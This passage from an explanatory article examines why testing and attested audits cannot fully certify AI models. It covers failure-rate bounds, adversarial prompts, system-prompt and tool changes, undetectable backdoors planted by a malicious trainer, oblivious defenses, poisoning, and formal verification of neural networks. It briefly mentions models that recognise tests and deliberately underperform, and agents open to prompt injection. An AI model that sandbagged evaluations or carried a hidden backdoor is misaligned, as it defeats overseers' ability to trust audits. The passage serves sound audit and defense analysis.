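which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. For n tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/n.

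| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | Up to 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Up to 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | Up to 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero in every row, but the tests can't establish that.

Three million tests of 100 tokens each would be affordable, costing about $17,400 at the prototype's enclave prices or $360 on its GPU. A single enclave like the prototype's would take more than five years to run them, so the auditor would have to use many at once.

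Marking the answers is harder. Schnabl and colleagues used a second, smaller model to identify toxic replies, and such a model makes mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, 10,000 apparently successful tests are consistent with up to 600 failures a day instead of 300.

The bound also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Attackers break this assumption because they choose their prompts. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. An audit of 10,000 random prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a prompt, and at a million ordinary prompts a day, one would appear about every three years. But an attacker who finds one can send it 1,000 times in an afternoon.

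The operator can break the assumption too, by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each user's message. In the prototype's toxicity test, the system prompt told the model to be a helpful assistant. If an operator instead tells the model to always stay in character as a pirate, every input differs from the tested ones, but the hash of the weights stays the same. The operator could include the system prompt in the enclave's measured image, which would let users detect a change, but finding out what the change does would require new tests.

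Giving a model new tools changes both its inputs and the consequences of its mistakes. A person may notice a wrong address in an e-mail the model drafts, but if the model can send the e-mail itself, the same mistake can give a patient's letter to a stranger. A model that reads web pages or messages is also open to prompt injection. Apple's new version of Siri can search a user's messages and act across apps, so tests of a model that only wrote text would be weak evidence about it.

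The AI panda's safeguards weakened during long conversations, so 10,000 one-question tests might have missed the problem. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

A malicious trainer can also build in a failure that tests will almost certainly miss. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden way to control the model's decisions. It then sells applicants a service that guarantees approval by making tiny changes to their applications, such as changing the last digits of the amount requested.

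The paper's first method uses digital signatures. If h is the honest model, the altered model h′ works roughly as follows:

h′(x) = the attacker's choice if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise

A tester without the company's private key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which h′ and h differ. This method works for any classifier, but the proof covers only testers who submit inputs and see the outputs. Someone who can examine the model's code might notice the signature check.

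The second method hides the backdoor even from someone with the complete model and its training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers used to start it. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden relies on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard to solve, and it covers only two simple kinds of model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that these models have a single layer and weights from a known random distribution, unlike the large pre-trained models in use today.

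An attested audit would not expose either kind of backdoor if the company planted it before the audit. The enclave would hash the altered model and record its excellent score, and users would receive that same model, so every signed statement would be true.

Later work has extended the theory to language models, but under demanding conditions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 result that uses program obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code so that it reveals almost nothing about how the program works. That result requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated code, which ordinary language models don't. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds that the type of obfuscation needed is still impractical. For an auditor, the 2022 result is therefore proof that testing alone can't rule out a backdoor, but not evidence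 that anyone has hidden one in a commercial language model.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The method depends on a simple, known pattern in the correct answers, which questions to a chatbot don't have. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 when the input is 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 can pick a random number, such as 12, and ask the model about 12 and about 19, which is 7 plus 12. The model answers 36 and 57, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The user has avoided the trigger without knowing what it was.

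*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. Any training process that can teach the model to recognise a trigger from those examples can also teach a defender's model to recognise it. A defender with full access to the model, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can therefore work out the trigger rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The result also doesn't cover attackers who set the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training, as the company in the bank example does.

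The bank could prevent that attack by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested this in 2022 but noted that it works only when the bank knows how the model should be trained. A bank that is also paying for the company's expertise doesn't know this.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof about every input in a given range. The gate model from the first section is simple enough to verify by hand. It opens the gate if length + 2 × height − 10 is above zero. For any car between 4.4 and 4.6 metres long and between 1.4 and 1.6 metres high, the score is at least

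4.4 + 2 × 1.4 − 10 = −2.8

and at most

4.6 + 2 × 1.6 − 10 = −2.2

so the gate stays shut for all of them. The proof doesn't cover the car with the trailer, which is outside the range.

When a program verifies a neural network, the range of possible outputs it calculates tends to widen with each layer, until it includes both acceptable and unacceptable results. The program then divides the inputs into smaller groups and checks each one separately. The number of groups can grow so quickly that the program runs out of time.

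Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verification programs. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The property to verify was that small changes to anywhere from one pixel to the whole image would not change the classification. The winning program solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

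The transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were much smaller. Those in the benchmark designed for them had 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100,000 times as many weights. The property was also modest, requiring only that the classification of a small picture stay the same when each colour value changed by at most 1 part in 255.

Models that are easier to verify are often less accurate. One image classifier in the competition classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66% of them, a program could also prove that the classification would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. For a version trained to withstand changes of up to 8 parts, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Such a proof also rules out any backdoor triggered by changes of that size to that image.

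The competition's only language benchmark used a network with about 4,000 weights that sorts sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate, unverified model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers took several rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting points. The programs then had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or whether the question is answered truthfully.

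Verification programs can also be wrong. In the competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and an unfinished program had 955. Many programs also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their calculations, so an output very close to the limit may fall on the other side of it when the network runs.

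Larger computers might eventually allow programs to verify larger networks, but a proof needs a precisely specified property. An example is that small changes to the pixels of a given image don't change its label. Nobody has written an equivalent for safe medical advice.

Verification is most useful for small networks with a narrow job. ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark, consists of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and about 13,000 weights, and engineers have written ten precise properties for them. An attested record could tie the hash of such a network to a proof instead of a test score. The aircraft's computer could then load only networks that have such a record.
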